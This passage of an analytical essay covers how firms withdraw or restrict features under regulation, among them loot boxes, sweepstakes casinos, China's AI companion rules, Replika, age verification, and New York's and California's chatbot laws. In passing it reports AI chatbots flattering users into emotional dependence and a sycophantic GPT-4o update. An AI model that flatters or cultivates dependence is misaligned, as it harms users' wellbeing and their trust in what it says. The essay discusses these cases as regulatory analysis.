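The challengers' prospects look poor. In May 2026 a different bench of the same court upheld laws in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka that made it a crime to offer online games for stakes, including rummy and poker. DT Next's *Not a fundamental right* reports that the judges saw no fundamental right to engage in betting and gambling. Companies led by Junglee, part of the gambling group Flutter, asked the court to review the decision. In October, *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the court had refused.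 The national act is a separate law, so the May ruling does not decide whether it is valid, but the ruling weakens the argument about games of skill.

If the challengers win, Dream11 could probably bring back its paid contests about as quickly as it stopped them, provided it has kept the code and its payment partners. Its users may be harder to get back, because by then some will have moved to other sites or lost the habit.

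### Loot boxes in Belgium

A ban does little if companies can ignore it, as happened with Belgium's ban on loot boxes, in-game purchases that give the player a random reward. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission announced that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and that it could have companies prosecuted for selling them without a licence. Many games could have kept running without loot boxes. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling them in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

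In 2022, Xiao's *Breaking Ban* found that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium still made money from random rewards (loot boxes) despite the ban. That share was higher than the international rates Xiao used for comparison. Among games rated suitable for ages 12 and over, the share was 80.2%. The data confirmed none of the three hypotheses Xiao had preregistered about how common loot boxes would be.

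Karhulahti (2022), who oversaw the peer review, pointed out in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"* that Xiao's definition of loot boxes was broad. In one game, a player apparently had to buy a pass, play to earn rewards and convert those rewards before opening a box, and a stricter definition would have lowered the total. The sample also covers only the 100 highest-earning games. A game that removed loot boxes might have earned less and dropped out of the top 100, so the study shows what Belgian players found in the top-earning games but not what share of companies complied.

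Xiao argues that the unenforced ban hurt the companies that obeyed it, because games that still sold loot boxes could take their places on the chart. One reviewer objected that a game moves up the chart when a rival leaves even if it gains no players. The objection is fair, but companies still have an incentive to ignore a ban if the authorities never act against their competitors, because obeying it loses them revenue and gains them nothing in return.

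Karhulahti also warned against calling the ban a failure too early. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who do not, and helmet use has risen from 35% to 60%. Later evidence from Belgium is less encouraging. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*, a web page that tracks the effects of this research, quotes a December 2024 report in which the Gaming Commission admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce". The commission concluded that a ban was not desirable but still wanted measures to protect players. A month later, an Antwerp court cited Xiao's evidence in a case against Apple and held that paid loot boxes were illegal. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before it ruled.

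### Sweepstakes casinos in the United States

Most sweepstakes casinos in the United States faced the same choice as Dream11 and chose differently. Their players use two virtual currencies, one only for play and another they can exchange for cash prizes. Legal Sports Report's *Indiana First To Ban Sweepstakes Casinos In 2026* (2026) lists six states that banned the model in 2025, including California and New York, and Indiana as the seventh. A tracker on the trade site Sweepsy lists twelve states with a ban but omits Nevada, one of the six from 2025, so any total is approximate.

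To comply, an operator could drop the second currency and keep the rest of the casino running as a free game. But Sweepsy's *Indiana Governor Signs Sweepstakes Bill* reports that most operators stopped doing business in states with bans. New York's legislature passed its ban in June 2025, and most operators had left before the governor signed it later that year, according to Legal Sports Report's *NY Sweepstakes Ban Bill Signed As Other States File For '26* (2025).

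The companies probably responded differently because the bans covered different shares of their markets. India's act closed Dream11's main market, so offering a free game there was better than offering none. A sweepstakes casino that left New York could still earn money in most other states, while a free version for New Yorkers would have cost money to run and brought in very little. Blocking a state is also legally safer than offering a modified casino and hoping the authorities agree it is now harmless.

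Leaving a state becomes less attractive as more states ban cash prizes. In August 2026 two more operators, Money Factory and CoinFrenzy, closed down entirely, which Dawson (2026), in *Two more sweepstakes sites go dark*, attributed to pressure from regulators. Operators that leave can also still be liable for their past conduct. In September, the operator VGW agreed to pay $8 million to New York's attorney general for having run illegal gambling platforms there (Dawson, 2026, *VGW agrees $8 million settlement with New York Attorney General*).

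States have also begun to target the companies that casinos rely on. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that the new laws seek to extend liability to payment processors, advertising partners and firms that license games, if they knowingly support an illegal operation. A bill that Wyoming's Legislative Management Council agreed to sponsor in November 2026 would make running a sweepstakes casino a felony. It would also apply to payment and hosting suppliers, according to ReadWrite's *Wyoming council backs felony sweepstakes casino ban* (2026). A payment firm or web host that fears prosecution can cut off a casino in a day, whether or not its owner intends to comply.

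## Withdrawing AI companions

A company can switch off an AI companion about as easily as a paid cricket contest, but a refund cannot replace what its users lose. In July 2026 the companies behind China's largest AI apps closed the feature that let people create a chatbot with its own name and personality and talk to it for months or years. The government's new rules still allowed such characters for adults under certain conditions, but the companies removed the feature instead of meeting those conditions. They also removed homework helpers and writing tools that the rules exempted.

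### China's rules for humanlike AI

Five Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The Measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers only services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, provide sustained emotional interaction, and are open to the public in China.

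Article 2 also exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools, as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction. Strictly, this exemption adds nothing, because a tool without such interaction does not meet the conditions for coverage anyway. It may reassure developers, but a homework helper loses the exemption if its conversations with a pupil become a sustained emotional interaction. The agencies did not define "sustained" or "emotional". The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, call for a definition that combines a general description with a list of examples.

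Providers of covered services have these main duties towards users:

| Duty | Users it protects | What the provider has to build |
|---|---|---|
| No virtual partners or relatives | Everyone under 18 | An age check, and a way to tell which characters are partners or relatives |
| A parent's or guardian's consent for other companions | Children under 14 | A consent process |
| A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Everyone | A timer |
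| A prominent warning when a user seems dependent | Everyone | A way to recognise dependence |
| Help in a crisis, and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | Everyone | Detection, staff and contact details |
| Options to copy and delete chat records | Everyone | An export tool |

A programmer could add the two-hour timer in a day or so. Recognising dependence is much harder, and the Measures contain no test for it. Article 8 also forbids providers from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and some companion apps fit that description fairly well.

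Providers must carry out their own safety assessment when they launch a companion service, when new technology changes it greatly, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the provider submits a report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the reports once a year and can order a provider that skipped the assessment to do one. The provider doesn't have to wait for approval, but app stores must check the assessment before they list an app with companions, and they can remove an app that breaks the rules.

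### What the three apps removed

Chinese apps call these characters "agents", although most of the controversy concerned agents that only talk. A user described a character, chose how it spoke and could publish it for others to use. In effect, an agent was a saved set of instructions to the app's general model, with its own record of past conversations, so companies could close the feature without changing the model. Users can presumably still ask the ordinary chat to play a boyfriend, but they can no longer save him as a separate character.

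Tencent's Yuanbao removed its agents on 30 June, according to *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (甄, 2026). Published accounts disagree about when ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would remove theirs. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) and TechNode date both notices to 4 July. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai dates both to 3 July, though its English edition gives "June 3", evidently a mistake for July.

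The best evidence for the timing of Doubao's notice is IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026), a news item time-stamped 22:21 on Friday 3 July, which reports that the notice was issued that evening. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen's notice followed on Saturday morning. Many people also first saw Doubao's notice on Saturday, which probably explains the confusion about the timing.

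The companies had known the final rules for 84 days before they told their users. Doubao's users had 12 days until the closure on 15 July. Alibaba gave Qwen's users less time. It closed humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July, six days after the notice, and its other agents on 15 July.

After the closure, Doubao's users could read their conversations and save them as screenshots or exported text until 15 October 2026. From then on, they would no longer be able to view or recover the data in the app. Qwen's users lost access at the closure. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* says that Qwen gave them nothing, which is a little harsh, because *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (王, 2026) reports that an updated version of the Qwen app let people export their conversations and view their agents' settings before the deadline.

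ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, where they could create new ones. Maoxiang's monthly users had fallen from a peak above 6 million to about 3.9 million by June, roughly a hundredth of Doubao's. Users could describe the old character again but could not transfer its memory of their conversations. Maoxiang's protection of children also looked weak. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* found that the app's privacy policy of 15 July said only that it "may" check a user's age.

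Nobody outside the companies knows how many characters disappeared. The commonly cited figure of 8 million agents on Doubao dates from 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users. By spring 2026 it had 382 million. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents*, an essay on the closures, puts Qwen's total at only 19,000. Apps that had kept companions separate did not have to close anything similar. Baidu's Wenxin had already moved its companions to an app called Yuexia, and Kimi offered only agents that carry out tasks.

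### Why they also removed exempt tools

In their notices, ByteDance attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" and Alibaba to upgrades and maintenance. Neither company gave the new rules as its reason, and neither answered Caixin's questions. Outsiders have offered several explanations, which are compatible with each other.

Fear of fines is the least convincing explanation. Where no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious breach is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers, which is a negligible sum for ByteDance. But the authorities can also make a provider stop registering new users or close the service, and app stores can remove the app. Because stores remove whole apps, a dispute about companions could have removed a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users from the stores. A lawyer quoted in 虎嗅's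 *你的AI对象，要被强制"下线"了* (2026) considered it very risky to run tools and companions in one app under a single system of controls, and thought moving companions to a separate app was the safest solution.

On 26 June Shanghai's internet regulator announced that a campaign had removed more than 14,000 illegal agents, including some for undressing people in photographs. It had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the new rules, according to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026). This is only indirect evidence about Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, whose owners are based in other cities.

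None of this explains why the companies also removed tools, when they might have sorted their agents and kept the harmless ones. According to the essay on the closures, the Chinese video site Bilibili had over 2,000 moderators checking a million items a day in 2022. At that rate, a similar team could have read the descriptions of 8 million agents in eight days. If the number of agents had grown as fast as Doubao's user numbers since 2024, there would have been nearly 120 million, and the work would have taken about four months, but the rules took effect 96 days after they were published. ByteDance could still have shortened the job by sorting the agents with its own models or checking only those that people still used.

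Sorting agents by their descriptions would not have been enough because, according to 虎嗅, users can coax even a tool into becoming an emotional companion. A company that kept its tools would have had to monitor every conversation for this or accept that the Measures covered some of the agents it had treated as exempt.

### The cost of checking conversations

The essay argues that such watching is impossibly expensive. A moderator checks an ordinary video once, so the cost of moderating a video site grows in proportion to the number of videos, but an agent produces a different conversation for every user. The essay therefore estimates that the cost grows as O(M × K^L), where M is the number of agents, K can be read as the number of directions a conversation may take at each round, and L is the number of rounds.

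The formula counts possible conversations. If a conversation can go in ten directions at each round, a single agent has 100 possible conversations after two rounds and 10^30 after 30. No one could read them all, so review before publication cannot be complete. A study buddy with a harmless description may give dangerous advice in the thirtieth round, and a reviewer who reads only the description will miss it.

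A company only has to check conversations that take place. If a program checks each message between the user and the model, the cost grows in proportion to the number of messages, regardless of how many other conversations were possible. The company already runs a large model to write every reply, and the cost of running a smaller model to check those replies grows at the same rate as the cost of writing them.

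The checking program needs some context, because a line that is harmless alone can be alarming after the ones before it. If it reread the whole conversation each time, its work would grow with the square of the conversation's length. One woman told Sixth Tone that she had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character on Doubao (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Rereading that whole conversation at each message would mean reading about 612 million messages in total. A program that read only the latest 50 each time would read about 1.75 million, and its work would again be proportional to the conversation's length.

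Human staff would have to handle the difficult cases, but the team need not be enormous. If one in a hundred of Doubao's monthly users sent 50 messages a day to a character, they would send 191 million messages a day. If the program passed one in a thousand of these to a person, about 380 moderators working at Bilibili's pace could handle them. Reading a conversation takes longer than checking most posts, so the team might need to be several times larger, but ByteDance could afford it.

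The essay's argument would also apply to ordinary chat in Doubao and conversations on Maoxiang. Both can go in just as many directions, yet ByteDance kept them open. The essay acknowledges that safeguards have to work while people are talking, and cites Character.AI, an American companion app where checks on characters did not prevent a 14-year-old user's suicide. That is a good reason to check live messages, but it does not show that doing so costs too much.

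Dependence is harder to detect than dangerous content. A program can catch a message about suicide, but a person who talks to a character for five hours a day may never send a message that looks unusual. The company has to examine behaviour over weeks and decide where affection becomes dependence. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026) reports that on 4 July the government had still not published detailed standards. According to Just Security, the safety assessment does not treat dependence as a separate category. The companies would have had to spend money on a detection system without knowing whether the regulator would accept it.

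### Little to lose

Companies also had little financial reason to make the effort, because galleries of user-made agents earn very little. The essay compares them with OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024. Users had created 3 million custom chatbots for it, of which about 159,000 were public and active, and the median creator earned between nothing and $100 a month. The essay also estimates that Doubao costs 1.3 to 2.4 billion yuan a day to run and earns less than 1 million. Those figures are weak evidence about the agents because they cover the whole app, and the cost estimate implies an implausible 6.5 to 12 yuan a day for each daily user.

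Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), thought the companies wanted to spend less on businesses with limited commercial prospects as well as reduce their legal risk. 虎嗅 reports that, once a company excludes people who want pornography, at most about 30% of the remaining users of companion apps return the next day. It also describes a companion start-up that closed in 2025 with 100,000 monthly users because its subscription revenue covered only its advertising costs.

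Low earnings explain the breadth of the removal better than the cost of checking does. The new rules set a date by which the companies had to spend money on their agents or close them, and agents that brought in almost nothing were not worth sorting, even if many were lawful. Maoxiang, which sells subscriptions at 25 yuan a month, stayed open although it has far more companions to supervise in proportion to its size. The companies had tolerated the poor earnings for years, so they probably would not have closed the agents without the rules.

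The essay proposes a reasonable test: if the companies do not bring back even their tools, the cost of complying was not the main obstacle. When a Southern Metropolis Daily reporter asked about this in July, Qwen and Yuanbao did not answer. People in contact with the platforms expected tools to return before companions. None of the three companies appears to have announced a return since then, and Doubao's feature was still closed in early September. This favours low earnings as the explanation, although the companies may also be waiting for detailed standards.

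### What the users lost

The most detailed accounts come from women in their twenties. A 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, surnamed Li, spent nearly two years talking to a character based on Scaramouche, from the video game *Genshin Impact*, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had helped her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and that ByteDance had in effect ended their relationship. She understood the regulation but not the abruptness. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, also 24 and perhaps the same person, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend and cried for days.

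The woman with 35,000 messages had modelled her character on a former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She became addicted to it, and it made her cling to the past. Her case supports the regulation, because the agencies wanted to prevent this kind of dependence. But closing the feature did not end her dependence. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to recreate the character on another platform, and found neither version satisfying. She said she would gladly pay Doubao to have the original back.

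Journalists look for the most affected people, so these stories do not show how common such grief is. The headline on Fu's article mentions millions of bereaved users, but neither company has published how many people kept a companion. Some parents were relieved, according to Just Security. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 companion app users in mainland China, in which people who used the apps more were more attached, and more attached users were less lonely and reported greater wellbeing. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the results cannot show whether the apps reduced loneliness or whether less lonely people became more attached.

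Users also lost control of their chat records. Article 16 of the Measures requires providers to let people copy these records, although The Next Web states that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. Article 16 does not require a format that another app can read, so a company can comply by providing plain text. The requirement took effect on 15 July, five days after Alibaba closed Qwen's humanlike agents, which was too late for many users. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that companies should give users ways to mourn, to save memories and to move their characters elsewhere.

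Many of those who complained wanted a less drastic change. Some suggested real-name checks to keep children out or a paid version for adults, according to Lv (2026) in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. The Measures would have allowed both if the companies also met the other duties.

### Replika's erotic role-play

Keeping a companion while removing part of its behaviour can also upset users, as happened with the American app Replika. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, users well beyond Italy found that their companions refused erotic role-play they had previously engaged in. The order applied only to Italy and did not require this change, so the evidence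 linking the two is mainly their timing.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used the update as a natural experiment because Luka had imposed it on existing users. They examined users' reactions and tested their explanation in experiments. Many users felt that the companion was no longer the same individual. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Users of companion apps also reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and they mourned its loss more than that of other products.

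Users' reports of closeness do not show how long their grief lasts, and those who complain in public are likely to be the most attached. The explanation still fits what happens when companies change companions for other reasons. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese firms selling these apps abroad upset many users when they replace the underlying model, even with a better one, because the character changes. A filter on erotic messages is a small engineering change to one layer of the product, but for many users it removes the person they knew, so they lose more than the list of blocked messages would suggest.

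In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February have erotic role-play back, but not those who joined later. This grandfathering by account is a sensible compromise if the Harvard-led study is right, because new users have no earlier companion to miss. It did less to address the authority's concerns, since an old account could belong to a child as easily as a new one. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million over the legal basis for its data processing and its missing age checks, problems that neither removing nor restoring the feature had addressed.

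ByteDance could not have copied this compromise in full, because the Chinese Measures have no exemption for existing users or services. But it could have stopped people from creating new characters when the rules came out in April, and spent the next three months checking the ages of those who already had one. This would have given users more than 12 days to prepare and left the company with fewer accounts to bring into compliance by 15 July.

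## Limiting a feature by age or place

A company can also keep a feature for most of its users and remove it only for those a rule protects. ByteDance might have done this with its AI companions in China, and from 1 January 2027 New York will require it of almost every company that offers a chatbot there. A feature flag can turn a function on for one account and off for another, so this takes little programming, but the company needs to know users' ages and locations to decide who keeps the feature.

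### Checking a user's age

The most exact age check uses documents. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and often films their own face so that software can compare the two. A child can still borrow a parent's licence. Some adults have no document, and others refuse, with some reason, to hand one over. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled its age appeals.

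Face estimation software guesses an age from a selfie and needs no document, but the guess is rough. When NIST tested six algorithms in 2024, the average error on a set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in its 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. Newer software is probably better, but even a two-year error matters a great deal near the age of 18.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. With an average error of 3.1 years, about 45% of people aged seventeen and a half would be estimated as 18 or older. If a company raised the minimum estimated age to 25, only about 3% of them would pass. But 78% of 22-year-olds and one in ten 30-year-olds would also fail and have to show a document.

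A company can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI began applying age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The signals include the times of day someone uses the service, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave at signup, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports. Most users don't have to do anything, and the check can run on existing accounts. Because the prediction can change, ChatGPT may move an account to the teenage version even if it has long had the adult one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

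ChatGPT's age detection has put some adults in the teenage version by mistake. To get out, they go through an outside company, Persona, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Most people therefore avoid an identity check, but adults mistaken for teenagers still need one to get the adult version.

### An illustration of the errors

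Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million users, 15% of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors. Then 150,000 minors keep the feature and 850,000 adults lose it. Adults make up 39% of the users who lose it, even though the check is equally accurate for both groups, because the service has far more adults than minors.

The check wrongly blocks more adults for each minor it blocks when minors are a smaller share of users. If minors were only 5% of users, the check would remove the feature from 450,000 minors and 950,000 adults. Appeals help, but if half of the misjudged adults in the original example proved their age, 425,000 would still lack the feature.

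The invented rate for minors is close to a real one. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, 180,000 minors in the example would keep the feature. A company can catch more of them by treating doubtful accounts as minors, but doing so also takes the feature from more adults.

### Blocking a place

To block a feature in one place, a company usually looks up each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a database of rough locations. This works well for countries but less well for American states, because a mobile network may route a phone's traffic through a neighboring state. A phone's GPS is more exact, but the user has to let the app read it. Anyone can get around an IP check with a VPN, a service that passes traffic through a computer somewhere else.

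OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for visitors in Italy on 31 March 2023, the day after the country's data protection authority issued an order against the service. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's personal data, did not properly inform them and did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people aged 13 and over. OpenAI also refunded recent subscribers.

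*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose, so many programmers had probably found a way back to ChatGPT.

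OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. Italian users now had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter a date of birth, but the check relied on users to answer truthfully. The company also explained more clearly how it used personal data in training, gave Europeans a form for objecting to this, and let people ask it to delete false information about them, though it said it could not yet correct such errors in the model. Four weeks were enough because all these changes were to web pages, accounts and procedures.

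Blocking users in Illinois removed specialised products but left general ones available. In August 2025 the state banned AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it treat their clients. The Associated Press reported in September that Ash, a mental health app made by Slingshot AI, had blocked users in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, stayed available but changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care".

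ChatGPT also stayed available, because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy. People in Illinois who lost access to Ash could describe the same troubles to a general assistant or use a VPN. Slingshot AI complained about this, and the complaint is fair even though the company had an interest in making it. A ban that depends on a product's purpose is easy to enforce against companies that are open about that purpose.

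### Who must comply in New York

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, avoids that gap by covering almost every chatbot. The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Despite the name, this describes ChatGPT as well as Replika. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that no regulation or ruling has yet applied the definition to a particular product.

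A customer service bot or a research or technical assistant is exempt from the law only if it cannot respond on other topics. A homework helper that can also chat about football is therefore probably covered. General models will discuss almost anything, so a company would have to work hard to keep one to its subject. Tools that a business uses internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

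An operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot, may offer the twelve "unsafe" features to a user in New York only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to establish that the user is not one. It must therefore treat any user whose age it has not checked as a minor.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York business lobby on an earlier draft, calls these conditions contradictory because the law defines a minor by the operator's actual knowledge but requires the operator to check everyone. Both provisions remain in the final text, but they conflict less than the memo claims. The duty to check stops a company from staying ignorant on purpose, and the knowledge standard protects a company whose honest check fails. In the illustration, the 150,000 minors the check missed would probably not count as violations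 if the method was reasonable.

Until the state issues detailed rules, an age-check method is acceptable if it reasonably guards against evasion and keeps little information. Operators may accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information they collect for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

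The law covers people who are physically in New York, whether or not they live there, and it does not excuse an operator that gets a user's location wrong. It still applies to a teenager in Brooklyn who uses a VPN to appear in Ohio. To be safe, a company would have to check ages nationwide, or at least treat VPN connections as if they came from New York.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not specify whether violations are counted by user, conversation or message. If they are counted by user, offering the features to 1,000 unchecked New Yorkers could cost up to $25 million. A court can also order a company to give up its profits and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a large company, destroying an algorithm could cost far more than the fine.

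### The twelve features

The twelve features are in different layers of the product, and a company can remove some of them much more easily than others. The changes in the right-hand column are estimates.

| Unsafe feature | Main change needed |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has feelings, even as a fictional character | New instructions, and no human characters |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them | New instructions, and no companion characters |
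| Offering personal opinions or emotional appeals | New instructions, probably fine-tuning |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Fine-tuning, and tests across many conversations |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | New instructions |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | Turning off memory |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine | A notice and new instructions |
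| Other companion-like or deceptive designs that the attorney general specifies | Unknown until the rules appear |
| Endorsing or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Filters and refusal training |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | A filter that reads the conversation so far |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety | Different goals in training and product design |
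| Sexually explicit material | Filters and refusal training |

Sexual content is the easiest conversational feature to remove for one group of users. A filter can usually recognise it in a single message, and the company can use the same model for everyone while filtering minors' accounts more strictly than adults'. When the filter catches something, the chatbot refuses, and the user loses little else.

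Flattery has no such clear mark. "This is a strong essay" is flattery only if the essay is weak, so a filter would have to grade the essay before it could judge the reply. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) finds that the text of the law does not settle whether a chatbot would be forbidden to call something a smart question. The company also can't simply block a flattering reply, because a pupil who asks for help with algebra still needs the algebra. It would have to rewrite the reply or generate a new one, which takes time and computing for every such message.

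The tendency to flatter also comes from the model's general training, because developers reward answers that people like, and people like praise. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and its other tests did not catch the problem. A company could give minors' accounts a system prompt like the one OpenAI used to tone that update down, which would reduce flattery but not end it. Fine-tuning a separate model for minors could reduce it further, but the company would then have to test and update that model alongside the adult one.

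The rules on emotion and memory also block harmless and even helpful uses. A chatbot could no longer play Juliet for a pupil studying *Romeo and Juliet*, because Juliet is a fictional human with feelings. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday, the literal wording forbids the chatbot to take the allergy into account.

Legislators broadened some of the clauses during revision. The flattery clause in the original January bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The same draft forbade chatbots to call themselves "I" or "me", a rule legislators later dropped. That rule would have made chatbots sound odd, but it would have been easier to test than the flattery clause, because a programmer could have checked compliance with a simple word search.

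### California's version

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, calls for a programme of protections, whereas New York lists prohibitions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It probably covers some general assistants, but it excludes certain video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

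| | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Users of unchecked age | Lose the twelve features | Get the children's protections |
| Standard | Outright ban | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviours, plus safe default settings |
| Flattery | Any | "Excessive" and out of proportion to the context |
| Memory | No personal information from earlier sessions | Off by default, but a parent can change this |
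| Time limits | None | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day by default |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents |
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

California's wording is easier to apply to a real conversation. Its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could remember a child's peanut allergy. California also requires more paperwork. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), operators must assess the risks to children before they release or substantially change a chatbot. Outside auditors must inspect operators every two years, beginning by 2029, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

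An operator that does not want to check ages can apply the children's rules to everyone in California, but it would have to keep the time limits and the memory setting on every account until it knew the user was an adult. Few companies will want to cut off paying adults after two hours a day, so most will probably check ages. An operator that excludes children altogether avoids nearly all the other duties, and smaller companies may find this the cheapest option.

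For apps, checking age should cost little. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and to pass an age bracket to each app, though the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered. For chatbots in a web browser, the operator has to meet the standard in the state's social media rules, whose current draft does not accept a user's own statement of age. A teenager who enters a false age could therefore pass as an adult in the app but not on the website. New York's interim rules also don't accept an adult's own statement, so the operating system's signal may not be enough there, and a company that serves both states may have to buy a second check.

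### Character.AI's simpler answer

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or imitated characters, chose to remove open-ended chat for minors rather than try to make it safe for them. On 29 October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits but with no law requiring the change, it announced that users under 18 would lose the feature by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chat to two hours a day and lowered the limit in stages. The 27 days' notice was more than twice what Doubao's users later received. Character.AI's chief executive said that fewer than one in ten users had declared themselves under 18.

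The company replaced chat, an ability of the model, with separate features. These were video-making tools and Stories, in which a teenager picks characters and a setting and makes choices as the plot goes on. The company identified minors with its own age model and outside services including Persona, so the restriction still depended on the age check.

After the change, Character.AI still faced lawsuits over harm to minors from its earlier conduct, and in January 2026 it and Google settled several of them, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The company may need to redesign Stories again for New York, because the characters in Stories are fictional humans with feelings and the law makes no exception for fiction.

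### Preparing for 1 January 2027

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill's text and Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The original bill would have taken effect on the 180th day after signature, which would have been 26 April 2027. The final version set a fixed date instead, so the longer the bill waited for the governor, the less notice companies had. Bot Mutiny also found a news report giving 1 June 2027. An approval memo that accompanies the law might explain the difference, but a company would be unwise to plan for a date later than 1 January.

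OpenAI is better prepared than most. It already sorts accounts by age, blocks sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm, among other things, on accounts it flags as teenage, and offers two ways to appeal. It is uncertain whether the attorney general will accept predicting age from behaviour as a reasonable method, and whether the teenage version is plain enough to satisfy the clauses on opinions and flattery. The company also has other reasons to hurry, since eight states sued it in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children.

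The law firm Fox Rothschild was advising companies to reconsider how they handle minors before the governor signed the bill. A company that has no age check by the deadline can still give every New Yorker the version for minors. This requires no personal information and suits a shopping or study assistant, whose adult users would hardly notice, but a companionship app would lose the feature it sells.

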